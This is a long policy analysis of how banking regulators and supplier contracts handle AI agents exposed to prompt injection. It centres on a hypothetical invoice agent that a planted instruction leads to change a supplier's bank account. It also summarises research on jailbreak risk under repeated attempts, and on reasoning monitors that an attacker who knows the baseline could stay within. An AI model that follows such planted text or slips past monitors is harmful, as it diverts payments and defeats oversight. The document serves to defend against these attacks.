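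The researchers tried this on a borrower who had an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The rules in the prompt made this borrower a medium risk. The researchers worded the request for a classification in five ways, with 100 runs of each at three randomness settings. The model sometimes answered "high", and how often it did so depended heavily on the wording. Telling it to review the debt ratio didn't fix the problem.

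This is a good test for a bank that wants consistent answers, but it doesn't measure how well the agent resists an attacker. If an attack made the invoice agent change a supplier's account in 1% of runs, the total variation distance would be only 0.01, which would look stable. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.5%, there is about a 61% chance that it won't appear in 100 runs. The researchers acknowledge that rare events may go unobserved. Their method also allows for costs, so a rare theft could outweigh many harmless differences. Validators could include attack text among the changes to the prompt, but they would still need someone to write the attacks and improve them.

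Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. They estimated each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, even when that probability was low, and extrapolated from the ten most dangerous prompts. With 900 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A bank could use this method to estimate how an agent will behave over a year of ordinary invoices, but it assumes that the test prompts resemble the later ones and that attackers don't adapt.

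*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who makes repeated attempts. In its model, the success rate varies between targets according to a beta distribution. The share of targets that survive N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^-α, where α is small if many targets are very hard to break. With α = 0.4, for example, about 40% of the targets that survive N attempts would also survive 10N.

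Using 100 attempts per target, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. The tests covered users' attempts to extract forbidden content, but not planted instructions. The method corrects the formula for differences between targets, but it treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't account for attackers learning from earlier attempts.

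Narayanan and Nagaraj come closest to addressing an adversary. In July, they proposed replacing the bank's list of models with a graph that software would update automatically. Each agent is a point, and a line connects it to every agent that uses its output. If one agent fails a test, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The proposal deals well with changes after approval, because the software would also suspend an agent when the supplier changed the underlying model or a developer changed the prompt, until the agent had passed its tests again.

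Their materiality score includes permissions, but it has a flaw. The score is 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools. Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy runs from 1 to 5, and tools is the total severity of the agent's tools, capped at 20. Only agents that score at least 28.5 must pass prompt injection tests.

If a person approves every action, an agent's autonomy is 1 and its highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. However dangerous its tools are, that score puts it in the lowest of three tiers, which requires only checks on the pattern of outputs. If a person instead reads a log of the agent's actions each day, its autonomy is 3 and its highest possible score is 26. A bank could therefore skip the injection tests for an agent that can wire money because someone will see the transfer the next day.

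The score also barely depends on who writes the agent's inputs. A tool that reads outside data adds only 0.2 points more than one that reads the bank's own data.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would also monitor the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. Software would convert this text into numbers, average the latest 100 runs and compare the result with an approved baseline. A single redirected run would make up only 1% of that average, so it could easily go unnoticed. The researchers leave open how to stop an attacker who knows the baseline and stays within it. Their simulation used artificial numbers in place of real reasoning, so it shows that the accounting works but not that the monitor would catch an attack.

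### Agents that help validators

Banks may also give validation work to agents. These agents would read the documents that a model's developers submit, so a developer who wanted a quick approval, or a supplier who wanted a sale, could use prompt injection by hiding an instruction in the documentation. The risk is greater when the bank is validating another agent, because the evidence may include transcripts of attack tests, which contain text written to redirect a language model.

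In November, Ahmadi Achachlouei proposed a way to test whether such an agent is worth having. The baseline is a workflow without a language model, in which software tracks the evidence and runs fixed tests. The usual comparison, with manual practice, credits the agent for improvements that ordinary software could provide. Under the proposal, the agent gets credit for detection only if it finds a fault that the baseline workflow missed. It may read records and propose findings, but it can't skip tests, decide how serious a fault is or approve a model. The design treats everything the developers submit as evidence, never as instructions.

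The trial used six versions of an invented credit scorecard, with five faults among them. The baseline workflow reported three. One of the two it missed was poor calibration for a group of borrowers, who had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. The developer had described the calibration as acceptable in a note.

No language model took part. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripts that imitated different kinds of validator. One was ideal, and the other four had typical flaws:

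- repeating what the baseline had already reported
- escalating every case
- reporting harmless differences as faults
- believing the developer

The four flawed scripts tied on simple measures, each getting four of six cases right and finding three of five faults. None of them found anything the baseline had missed, while the ideal script found both of the remaining faults. The script that accepted the developer's claims endorsed all three false statements it encountered. An agent influenced by a planted instruction might behave in much the same way, and it would have scored no worse than the others on the simple measures.

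Earlier versions of the test had nine defects, even though each version had passed all its internal checks. One defect was that the software that compared two models never ran the model under test, so every comparison succeeded. Most of the security controls, including the limits on what an agent may do, are still proposals that the accompanying code doesn't enforce.

The cost is uncertain too. In one worked example, with $100,000 of fixed costs spread over 20 validations, the agent would have to save more than 34 hours of staff time per validation to pay for itself. A planned pilot will test a real agent on 12 families of cases, but even if the agent makes no serious mistake in any of them, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

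## How do model risk rules outside the United States treat agents?

The UK, Canadian and Singaporean texts are all broad enough to cover the invoice agent, so a bank in those countries can't rely on an exclusion like the one in SR 26-2. But the new Canadian and Singaporean texts have not taken effect yet, and Canada's leaves manipulation to separate guidance on cyber risk.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI guidelines in late 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial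 sector*). The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued general principles on AI in 2019 and a circular on generative AI and consumer protection in 2024. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to banks as well as to other companies.

| Text | Does it cover the invoice agent? | Does it name manipulation? | Does it require tests for it? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | Probably; outputs can be "quantitative or qualitative" | No | No | No, supervisory expectations |
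| Canada, E-23 | Yes; a model "processes input data to generate results" | No | No; it refers cyber risk to other guidelines | No, supervisory expectations |
| Canada, AI bulletin of July 2026 | Yes; it is about generative and agentic AI | Yes, "prompt injection" | No; banks "can consider" them | No |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | Yes; all AI, including agents | The 2025 consultation paper did | Life cycle controls from October 2028; more guidance on agents may follow | No, but MAS can take compliance into account |
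| Hong Kong, AI principles and circular | Yes, under the 2019 principles | They ask for cybersecurity measures | Model validation in general | No, supervisory expectations |
| EU, AI Act | Yes, but not as a high-risk system | Yes, for high-risk systems | High-risk systems must resist it | Yes |

### How Canada would handle the invoice agent

Canada's earlier guideline, from 2017, covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. Until May, a Canadian bank can still argue that an agent is not a model because it produces no such estimates.

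That argument no longer works under the new definition, which covers statistical techniques, assumptions and AI methods that turn input data into "results" of any kind. According to the letter that accompanied OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, some respondents found this too broad, but OSFI left it "intentionally broad". Others asked whether banks could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no blanket exclusion and told banks to rate each model according to its use. It also declined to write separate principles for generative AI.

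The definition says a model's results should be in a format that is "useful and meaningful to business lines". This fits an agent awkwardly, because much of the invoice agent's output goes to a tool and no employee reads it. A client advisory by Deeth Williams Wall (2026) quotes a definition of AI that fits better, because it includes decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The invoice agent makes such a decision when it changes a supplier's account number.

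A Canadian bank applying OSFI's new guideline to its invoice agent would first have to find the agent, because OSFI expects banks to periodically survey all the models they use, including those from vendors.

The bank then rates the agent's inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. OSFI suggests factors such as autonomy, the reliability of input data, and potential operational, security or financial impacts. These factors suit an agent much better than the American measure of materiality, which ranked the invoice agent below a mortgage model. A rater who checked the reliability of inputs carefully would notice that anyone can email the agent an invoice.

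Rating inherent risk also makes it harder to justify lighter oversight of an agent because a person approves its actions. In the scoring system that Narayanan and Nagaraj proposed, such an agent always landed in the lowest tier. In Canada, approval is a control and should reduce only the residual risk, which OSFI doesn't expect banks to base a model's oversight on. A bank could still argue that an agent that needs approval has little autonomy and should therefore be rated lower.

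If the bank rates an agent's inherent risk as negligible, it can exempt the agent from most of the guideline, as long as it approves and tracks the exemption. A tool that summarises the bank's own memos may deserve an exemption. A tool that summarises contracts drafted by the other side's lawyers looks much the same on an inventory, but an outsider could plant text in those contracts.

If the agent isn't exempt, a reviewer independent of its developers assesses its design, data and limitations. The bank may approve the agent despite a known weakness if other measures compensate for it, such as phoning suppliers about changed accounts. The bank may also approve it if the people responsible justify using it anyway, which is a much weaker safeguard. OSFI also suggests limiting a model's scope. For the invoice agent, that could mean removing its permission to edit supplier records.

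The guideline also handles changes after approval fairly well. New data sources should prompt another review, as should changes to a model's "supporting operational components". Connecting the agent to another mailbox would be a new data source, and a new tool is arguably a supporting component. Respondents asked for a grace period to validate a vendor's updates after deploying them. OSFI refused, although a bank may write a policy that allows exceptions for limited uses. A bank that rents its language model would therefore need the vendor to keep the old version running until the new one has been reviewed.

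The minimum inventory record covers data sources, dependencies, approved uses and limitations, among other things, but has no field for an agent's tools or permissions. A bank could fill in every field without recording that the agent can change where payments go.

### Why manipulation falls to Canada's cyber guidance

OSFI's model risk guideline names several problems particular to AI, including bias, poor explainability and models that adjust their own parameters. It doesn't mention prompt injection or testing a model by attacking it. Its principle on data covers the data used to develop a model. The checks it suggests, such as looking for outliers and missing values, would not flag a hidden instruction in an invoice with an ordinary amount and date.

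Under OSFI's model risk guideline, banks should assess related risks such as cybersecurity when they deploy a model, which is the closest the guideline comes to addressing the manipulation of agents. For this assessment, OSFI refers banks to Guideline B-13, on technology and cyber risk, and Guideline E-21, on operational risk and resilience.

In July 2026, OSFI added a bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which does name prompt injection. Under B-13, the bulletin lists including prompt injection in adversarial testing and in threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. Adversarial testing of this kind is the right test for the invoice agent, but OSFI says only that institutions "can consider" the measures it lists.

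As a result, a bank's model reviewers and security team could both follow the guidance and still leave the agent untested against attack. The reviewers could reasonably assume that the security team will attack the agent, and the security team could reasonably treat that test as optional. OSFI asks for a multi-disciplinary approach to model risk. The groups it suggests involving early include data scientists, lawyers, ethics specialists and information technology staff, but it doesn't name security specialists.

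OSFI published the bulletin on 13 July, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*. A Reuters story carried by GDN Online reported that OSFI posted it the week after Reuters had asked about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. OSFI told Reuters that its approach was "technology-neutral" and that it focused on how institutions manage a technology's risks rather than on the technology itself.

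E-23 is not neutral in practice, because it already describes how statistical and machine-learning models tend to fail. Reviewers will look for the failures it describes, and adding manipulation to them would be no less neutral than including bias or drift. The case for neutrality is much like the American case against detailed rules, and a general duty to control a model does also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

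### Singapore's guidelines for all AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore avoided the question of what counts as a model by writing guidelines for AI in general. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

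MAS expects institutions to meet the guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028. In the year between, a bank could have a board-approved policy on agents without all the controls needed to carry it out. The phased start is reasonable for a bank that has to find and assess hundreds of systems, but it is harder to justify for an agent that already reads mail from strangers and can edit payment records.

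MAS's consultation paper on the guidelines listed prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, as risks that could lead to compromised responses from a generative AI model, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). That description fits a chatbot that gives a customer a false answer. For the invoice agent, a harmful action is the more serious result, and the agent's written response to the employee could still look normal.

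Tan reported that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agentic AI. MAS therefore seems to share the American agencies' view that agents may need guidance of their own. But US model risk guidance leaves agents out for now, while MAS's general guidelines already include them.

MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking one is not an offence. But MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk, so banks have more reason to follow them than a purely voluntary code.

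Much of the practical detail is in documents outside the guidelines. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two such documents from March 2026: a toolkit that MAS developed with banks, insurers and other firms, and a handbook on generative AI guardrails from a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore.

The most relevant document for agents is a July white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which MAS published with financial institutions and technology firms. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework for agents to carry out financial tasks safely, securely and reliably. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, which is also when JPMorganChase wants controls to operate. But the white paper is a proposal, and ignoring it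 doesn't in itself breach the guidelines.

### The UK's broad definition and the dispute over new rules

SS1/23 defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, and the output can be qualitative. The invoice agent fits this definition better than the American one because its language model calculates probabilities, even though the agent's output is text and requests to use tools.

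The PRA's principles in SS1/23 apply only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and these tend to be large institutions. A smaller British bank that lacks this permission could run an identical invoice agent without coming under SS1/23.

SS1/23 calls for the banks it covers to keep a model inventory, rate each model by its importance and complexity, have models independently validated and restrict those that perform badly. The PRA wrote it mainly for credit, pricing and capital models, and it contains no test for planted instructions. Since 2024, a British bank has therefore been able to treat an agent as a model and validate it thoroughly without ever testing it with simulated attacks.

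British authorities have so far preferred to apply existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI, mainly because the technology changes too quickly for detailed ones. It relies instead on general duties, including one to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. In January 2026, it opened a review of how more advanced AI, including agents, could change retail financial services.

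The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach the same month, concluding that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. It also recommended stress tests based on AI scenarios.

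The committee's request about senior managers matters most for the invoice agent. Personal accountability gives a manager a strong reason to prevent a theft, and it applies whether or not the agent counts as a model. But a manager is normally at fault only for failing to take reasonable steps. If no regulator or industry body has described reasonable steps against prompt injection, a manager may honestly believe that an accuracy test and a safety filter are enough. The request avoids the FCA's objection to detailed rules, because guidance on how much assurance a manager needs doesn't have to specify a filter or a model.

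### The EU's protection for high-risk systems

The AI Act addresses manipulation more directly than any other text in the table. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Hiding an instruction in an invoice to manipulate an agent is one such attempt.

The invoice agent doesn't get this protection, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main item for banks is assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Once the high-risk provisions apply, an agent that assesses people's loan applications would have to resist planted text, but an agent that decides which suspicious payments to release might not.

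This makes sense because the list is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act aims to prevent harms such as a person being wrongly refused a loan, whereas a bank that pays a thief mostly harms itself. But the list is a poor guide to which agents an attacker would want to control.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU supervisors, compared the Act with existing banking law and published its conclusions in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. A bank can therefore obey both sets of rules, but the finding gives little indication of whether those rules cover every agent that an attacker could redirect.

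The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers the models banks use to calculate capital requirements, so it doesn't apply to a payment agent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does apply to such an agent, as part of a bank's technology.

Hong Kong's rules distinguish between agents that deal with customers and those that don't. In its 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI, the HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stages of deployment. The invoice agent deals with suppliers, so only the HKMA's general principles of 2019 clearly apply to it. Those principles cover validation, monitoring and cybersecurity, but the HKMA wrote them three years before anyone used the term "prompt injection". A bank could apply them sensibly to an agent,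 provided it already understood the attack.

### What the Financial Stability Board proposes

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 10 June 2026. The FSB describes its proposals as a "menu" of 12 sound practices (FSB, 2026). At an event in July, it presented the report as a reference for boards and senior managers, and said that it didn't intend to create an international standard.

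According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the FSB wants stronger controls on agentic AI, which its report defines as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. A bank might say that the invoice agent isn't independent enough to count, because it follows a short routine and may wait for a person's approval. But it would be just as easy to redirect as a more independent agent. A definition based on what an agent reads and what it can change would be more useful for managing the risk of manipulation.

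Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the practices. Four concern organisation-wide governance, and six cover the life cycle of an AI system, including materiality, model selection, data, performance and human oversight. The rest deal with cyber and technology risk and with third parties. As in Canada, performance and cyber risk come under separate headings, and a bank could assign them to different teams.

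The FSB seemed unsure whether it had said enough about agents. It asked respondents whether the practices struck the right balance between the risks of all AI and those of newer forms, such as agentic AI. The *Response to Consultation* from the Singaporean government's Infocomm Media Development Authority answered the question of whether the practices were comprehensive by referring to its separate comments on agents.

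The consultation closed on 22 July, and the FSB planned a final report for October. The practices are optional, but Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors. It advises institutions to compare their own governance with the practices and keep a central AI inventory. For international banks, one inventory could serve for the UK, Canada and Singapore.

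### Does a broader definition lead to a better test?

Judging by these texts, a broader definition of "model" mostly brings the agent into the model inventory. SS1/23 has had a broad definition since 2023 but contains no test for planted instructions. Canada's broad definition and its suggested attack test are in separate documents. A supervisor could also ask for the test under cyber rules without deciding whether an agent is a model.

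Including an agent in the model inventory still has some value, because it gives the agent an owner, a record of where its data comes from, and an independent reviewer who might ask who can write that data.

Respondents told OSFI that some institutions could have hundreds of models and that validating all of them would be onerous. Agents that employees build for themselves could add many more. If reviewers divide their time evenly, they might spend less of it on the few agents that an outsider could manipulate into moving money. Under OSFI's approach, a model's risk rating should determine how much attention it gets. This works only if the rating reflects what an agent is permitted to do and what outside inputs it receives.

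OSFI could probably achieve more with a small change to the guidance than with another change to the definition. It could say that banks "should" run attack tests, rather than that they "can consider" them, for any agent that reads outsiders' text and can change records or move money. The bank would have to show what someone who controlled the agent's inputs could make it do, and which controls would prevent that. OSFI wouldn't need to prescribe an attack or a pass mark.

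## Do outsourcing rules reach the source of the attack?

Outsourcing rules work through a bank's contracts, so they reach the companies that supply the agent, including the developer of its language model, but not a criminal who hides an instruction in an invoice for the model to follow. A bank can ask those companies for test results, notice of changes and warnings about new attacks, but it is unlikely to get a promise that the model will resist such attacks.

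Banks depend heavily on such companies. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms about AI in 2026, and Wraight (2026) reported the results in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Of the respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. For those, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

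### What the rules ask of a bank

The main US text is the guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued in June 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) says it covers each stage of a supplier relationship, from planning and due diligence to contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since January 2025. The UK's PRA set out its expectations in a 2021 supervisory statement, SS2/21.

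All three regimes leave the bank responsible for work it outsources. In the joint US guidance, the OCC (2023) and its partner agencies wrote that using third parties "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibilities.

Suppose the bank buys its invoice agent from a software vendor, and the vendor rents the language model from a developer. Before signing, the bank carries out due diligence on the vendor's finances, experience, security and reliance on subcontractors. It should also ask who can write the text the agent reads and how the agent performed in attack tests. None of the three regimes lists these questions, but all are broad enough to cover them.

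The contract determines what the bank can demand later. The US agencies suggest terms on matters such as performance, audits, security incidents, subcontracting, liability and termination. DORA makes many of these terms compulsory. For example, every contract for technology services must describe the service levels and require the supplier to help if an incident affects the service. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit, and an exit plan with a transition period.

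Audit rights let the bank, or someone it appoints, examine the supplier's records and controls. A large supplier can't easily host hundreds of separate inspections, so the PRA accepts independent certificates and pooled audits, which several banks share. It still expects a bank to check that these are good enough for an important service.

Once the agent is running, the bank monitors the vendor's performance and security. It also has to consider the vendor's subcontractors, which here include the model developer. DORA requires a contract to state whether the vendor may subcontract a critical or important function and on what conditions.

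Exit plans are harder to write for an agent than for a data centre, because a replacement model may respond differently to the same attack. A bank that switched in a hurry from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 mini, which did much worse in the AgentDojo tests, could continue processing invoices but be much easier to steal from. A safer plan would name a replacement that the bank has already tested with attacks, or return the work to clerks.

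DORA's strongest terms might not apply to the invoice agent, because they cover only critical or important functions. A function is critical or important if its failure would materially impair the bank's financial performance, the continuity of its services or its compliance with legal obligations. Validating clients' payments would almost certainly qualify, but paying the bank's own cleaning bills probably wouldn't, even if the agent can edit every supplier's record. The bank could still try to negotiate these terms, but the vendor wouldn't have to agree.

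In the UK survey, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material. Operations and IT, where an invoice agent probably belongs, accounted for about 31% of all systems. Many agents may therefore get the lighter treatment.

### The chain behind the invoice agent

| Supplier | What it provides | What the bank can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The system prompt, filters and connections to tools | Attack tests of the whole agent, a list of subcontractors, notice of changes, audit rights | It can pass on only what the developer tells it |
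| Model developer | The language model | With a direct contract, test results and notice of new or retired versions; otherwise, whatever the vendor obtains | Weights, training data and methods are usually secret |
| Cloud host | The computers that run the model and software | Security certificates, audit rights, service levels, the location of data | It doesn't control how the model responds to text |
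| Providers of connected tools | Services such as text extraction or supplier look-up | Fixed tool descriptions, security checks, notice of changes | Staff may connect a tool without a negotiated contract |

The chain is shorter if a bank builds its own agents, as BNY does, and contracts directly with a model developer. Google develops and hosts models, so one contract could cover both.

A bank can also download a model with open weights and run it on its own computers. The model then changes only when the bank changes it. But the bank usually has no contract with the developer beyond a licence, so it has nobody to ask for test results or warnings.

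Outsourcing rules are most developed for the cloud host, the supplier that can do least about prompt injection. Regulators have long worried that a cloud service might fail or leak data, but every server could work normally during the attack on the invoice agent.

The vendor contract should also settle who keeps a record of the text the model reads, since investigators would need it after a bad payment. Banks often want suppliers to delete data quickly to keep it confidential, which could destroy the evidence. The bank can avoid this conflict by keeping the record itself.

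### An attacker outside every contract

The main objection to relying on these rules is that they are designed to control companies the bank chose. In indirect prompt injection, the danger comes from whoever wrote the document the agent reads. A bank can't carry out due diligence on an anonymous criminal or audit them, and it has no contract with them to end.

This is correct for letters from strangers, job applicants' CVs and most web pages. It is less true of the invoice, because the criminal is imitating a company that has a contract with the bank. The bank could require the real cleaning company to send invoices through a portal, register a phone number for confirming account changes and report a stolen password at once. These terms would help even if the criminal had broken into the company's mailbox and could send invoices from its real address.

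Outsourcing rules give the bank little reason to write such terms. DORA doesn't cover cleaning companies, because they don't provide technology services. The European Banking Authority published guidelines on other suppliers in September 2026, but they focus particularly on services that support critical or important functions, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). A cleaning contract would rank near the bottom on that measure. But a cleaning company's invoices are as useful to an attacker as a major technology company's, because the agent reads both.

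Due diligence can directly address the source of planted tool descriptions, because that source can be a supplier or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems. Such descriptions can redirect even a model that resists planted invoices. A contract could bar the supplier from editing a description without approval, and the bank's software could reject any description that differs from the approved copy.

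Even when outsourcing rules can't reach an attacker, they still reach the suppliers of the vulnerable agent. A bank can ask those suppliers for test results, notice of changes and incident reports, just as it can ask the maker of its safe what happened when someone tried to drill through it.

### Asking for tests, notice and warnings

A developer may already publish attack success rates for its model, but the bank can use its contract to require tests of the agent it is buying, with the same tools and system prompt. The bank should specify adaptive attacks, because a vendor has an incentive to report results from easier tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did very well against attacks that did not adapt, but worse against those that did. The test report should also give the model version and the number of attempts, and the bank should be able to repeat the tests.

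Notice of changes has to cover the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the model, since any of them can affect the agent's resistance to manipulation. It also has to pass from the developer through the vendor to the bank in time for the bank to test the change. If the developer gives the vendor 30 days' notice of a new model and the vendor spends 20 of them on its own checks before telling the bank, the bank has 10 days left. If its attack tests take three weeks, the bank must either run an untested agent or switch the agent off.

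A better contract term would let the bank keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. Developers often offer dated versions of their models for this purpose, although they eventually retire those versions. Delaying an update also has a drawback, because the update can make the model harder to manipulate. The bank might limit the agent's permissions while it decides whether to switch.

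DORA's notice requirement could miss an update that makes an agent easier to redirect. For critical or important functions, a supplier must report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only speed and availability, the supplier would not have to report such an update, because it affects neither. The bank would have to include attack resistance in the service levels for the duty to cover these updates.

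Industry members raised a similar concern at a February meeting of a UK forum on AI in finance. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they discussed limited visibility of how models are designed and changes that vendors make at short notice.

Supplier contracts typically define a security incident as unauthorised access to the supplier's systems or to the customer's data on them. A planted invoice involves no such access, because the model receives the text in the normal way and the agent uses permissions the bank gave it. Under that definition, the developer could discover that an attack works on its model and have no duty to tell the bank.

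The bank should ask for a wider duty that requires the developer to report new attack techniques that work on the model, even if the victim was another customer. This could be the most valuable of the three requests. Some attacks work on several families of models, so one bank's incident may be a warning to many others. The developer might reasonably resist sharing full details until it has improved the model's defences, but it could tell customers which permissions to suspend.

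Whether a bank gets any of this depends on its bargaining power. The US agencies acknowledge in their 2023 guidance that some contracts are hard to negotiate. They suggest that a bank judge whether it can accept the remaining risk, and consider using another supplier or doing the work itself. They add that banks may gain from negotiating as a group. This would help community banks most, since a large developer has little reason to rewrite its terms for any one of them. In the survey of UK firms that Wraight reported, 54% named applying model risk principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, and 49% named overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence.

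### Who pays for a successful attack?

Developers publish figures on prompt injection, but their standard contracts don't guarantee those figures. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service both provide the service "as is", apart from any warranties they state. Both cap most liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Each company promises to defend customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about prompt injection. Large banks can negotiate different terms, which they rarely publish.

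Liability caps can be much smaller than the loss. Suppose the bank pays its vendor $400,000 a year, and the vendor pays the developer $50,000 of that for the model. A criminal plants an instruction that makes the agent alter several supplier records, and steals $2 million. If both contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, the bank can recover at most 20% of the loss from the vendor, and the vendor can recover at most 2.5% of it from the developer.

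Even that would require the bank to show that the vendor broke a promise. If the vendor promised only to use reasonable security measures, it could point out that no developer offers a model immune to prompt injection. The bank would still owe the suppliers their money, because it paid a thief instead of them. Insurance might cover some of the loss, depending on whether the policy treats the agent's payments as fraud or as payments the bank authorised.

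There is a good argument for leaving most of the loss with the bank. The bank can easily prevent the theft by removing one of the agent's permissions or phoning the supplier. The developer can't see what the agent has permission to do, and a company that earns a few cents per invoice can't sensibly insure payments of any size.

Only the developer can train a rented model to resist planted text, and a developer that pays nothing when the training fails has less reason to invest in that training. Competition restores some of the incentive, because developers publish how often attacks on their models succeed and banks can compare the results. A fairer contract would hold each company liable for what it controls. The developer would pay if it concealed a known weakness, the vendor if it gave the agent a permission the bank had refused, and the bank if it skipped its own checks on payments.

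### Auditing a model from outside

The vendor section of SR 26-2 is about models that banks can't fully inspect. It doesn't apply to the invoice agent, but a bank could use the same method. Even if a vendor withholds its code, data or methodology, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies consider it sound practice for the bank to validate the product, or have an outside party do so, and then monitor it.

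They also recommend documenting, justifying and evaluating any changes made to fit a vendor's model to the bank's needs. This is the most useful part for an agent because the bank's system prompt, tools and permissions are all changes of this kind, and the bank can inspect them all.

Keeping a language model's weights secret hinders a bank's validators less than it seems. Validators can read the weights in a credit scorecard and work out how an extra $1,000 of income changes the score, but a language model has billions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether it will follow an instruction in an invoice. Even the developer mostly has to run the model to find out, and a bank can do that with a rented model.

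The developer has some advantages as a tester because it knows which attacks it used in training, can use the model's internal workings to search for new ones, and may see attempts against many customers. The bank knows its own tools, documents and payment process. The best audit would combine these strengths, for example by having the developer's specialists attack a copy of the bank's agent that can't make real payments.

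The contract should explicitly permit such tests. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for instance, prohibits customers from bypassing a model's safeguards to obtain harmful output, including by prompt injection, without Anthropic's authorisation. A bank testing its own agent by attacking it would want that authorisation in writing, along with similar consent from the vendor and the cloud host.

A certificate is a weak substitute for attack tests. Many technology suppliers offer a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The accountant might confirm that only approved staff can change the software. That is useful, but the report normally wouldn't measure how often the agent follows a planted instruction. A bank's procurement staff may collect the report, mark the security check as complete and never ask for attack tests.

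### Critical third parties

A regulator could demand things from a model developer that a single bank can't. The EU and the UK both have regimes for overseeing suppliers that many financial firms depend on. The lists of designated suppliers published by November 2026 under both regimes included Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

EU authorities published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. The authorities began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). These registers could understate how much banks depend on a model's developer, because a bank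 that rents the model through a cloud service may have its main contract with the cloud provider. DORA requires the list to be updated yearly, but a news search in early December 2026 found no second list.

DORA's criteria include how hard a supplier is to replace. Developers could argue that banks can easily switch models, particularly on a platform like BNY's that already offers several. That argument is sound for a chatbot that summarises memos, but weaker for an agent whose prompts, tools and attack tests the bank has built around one model.

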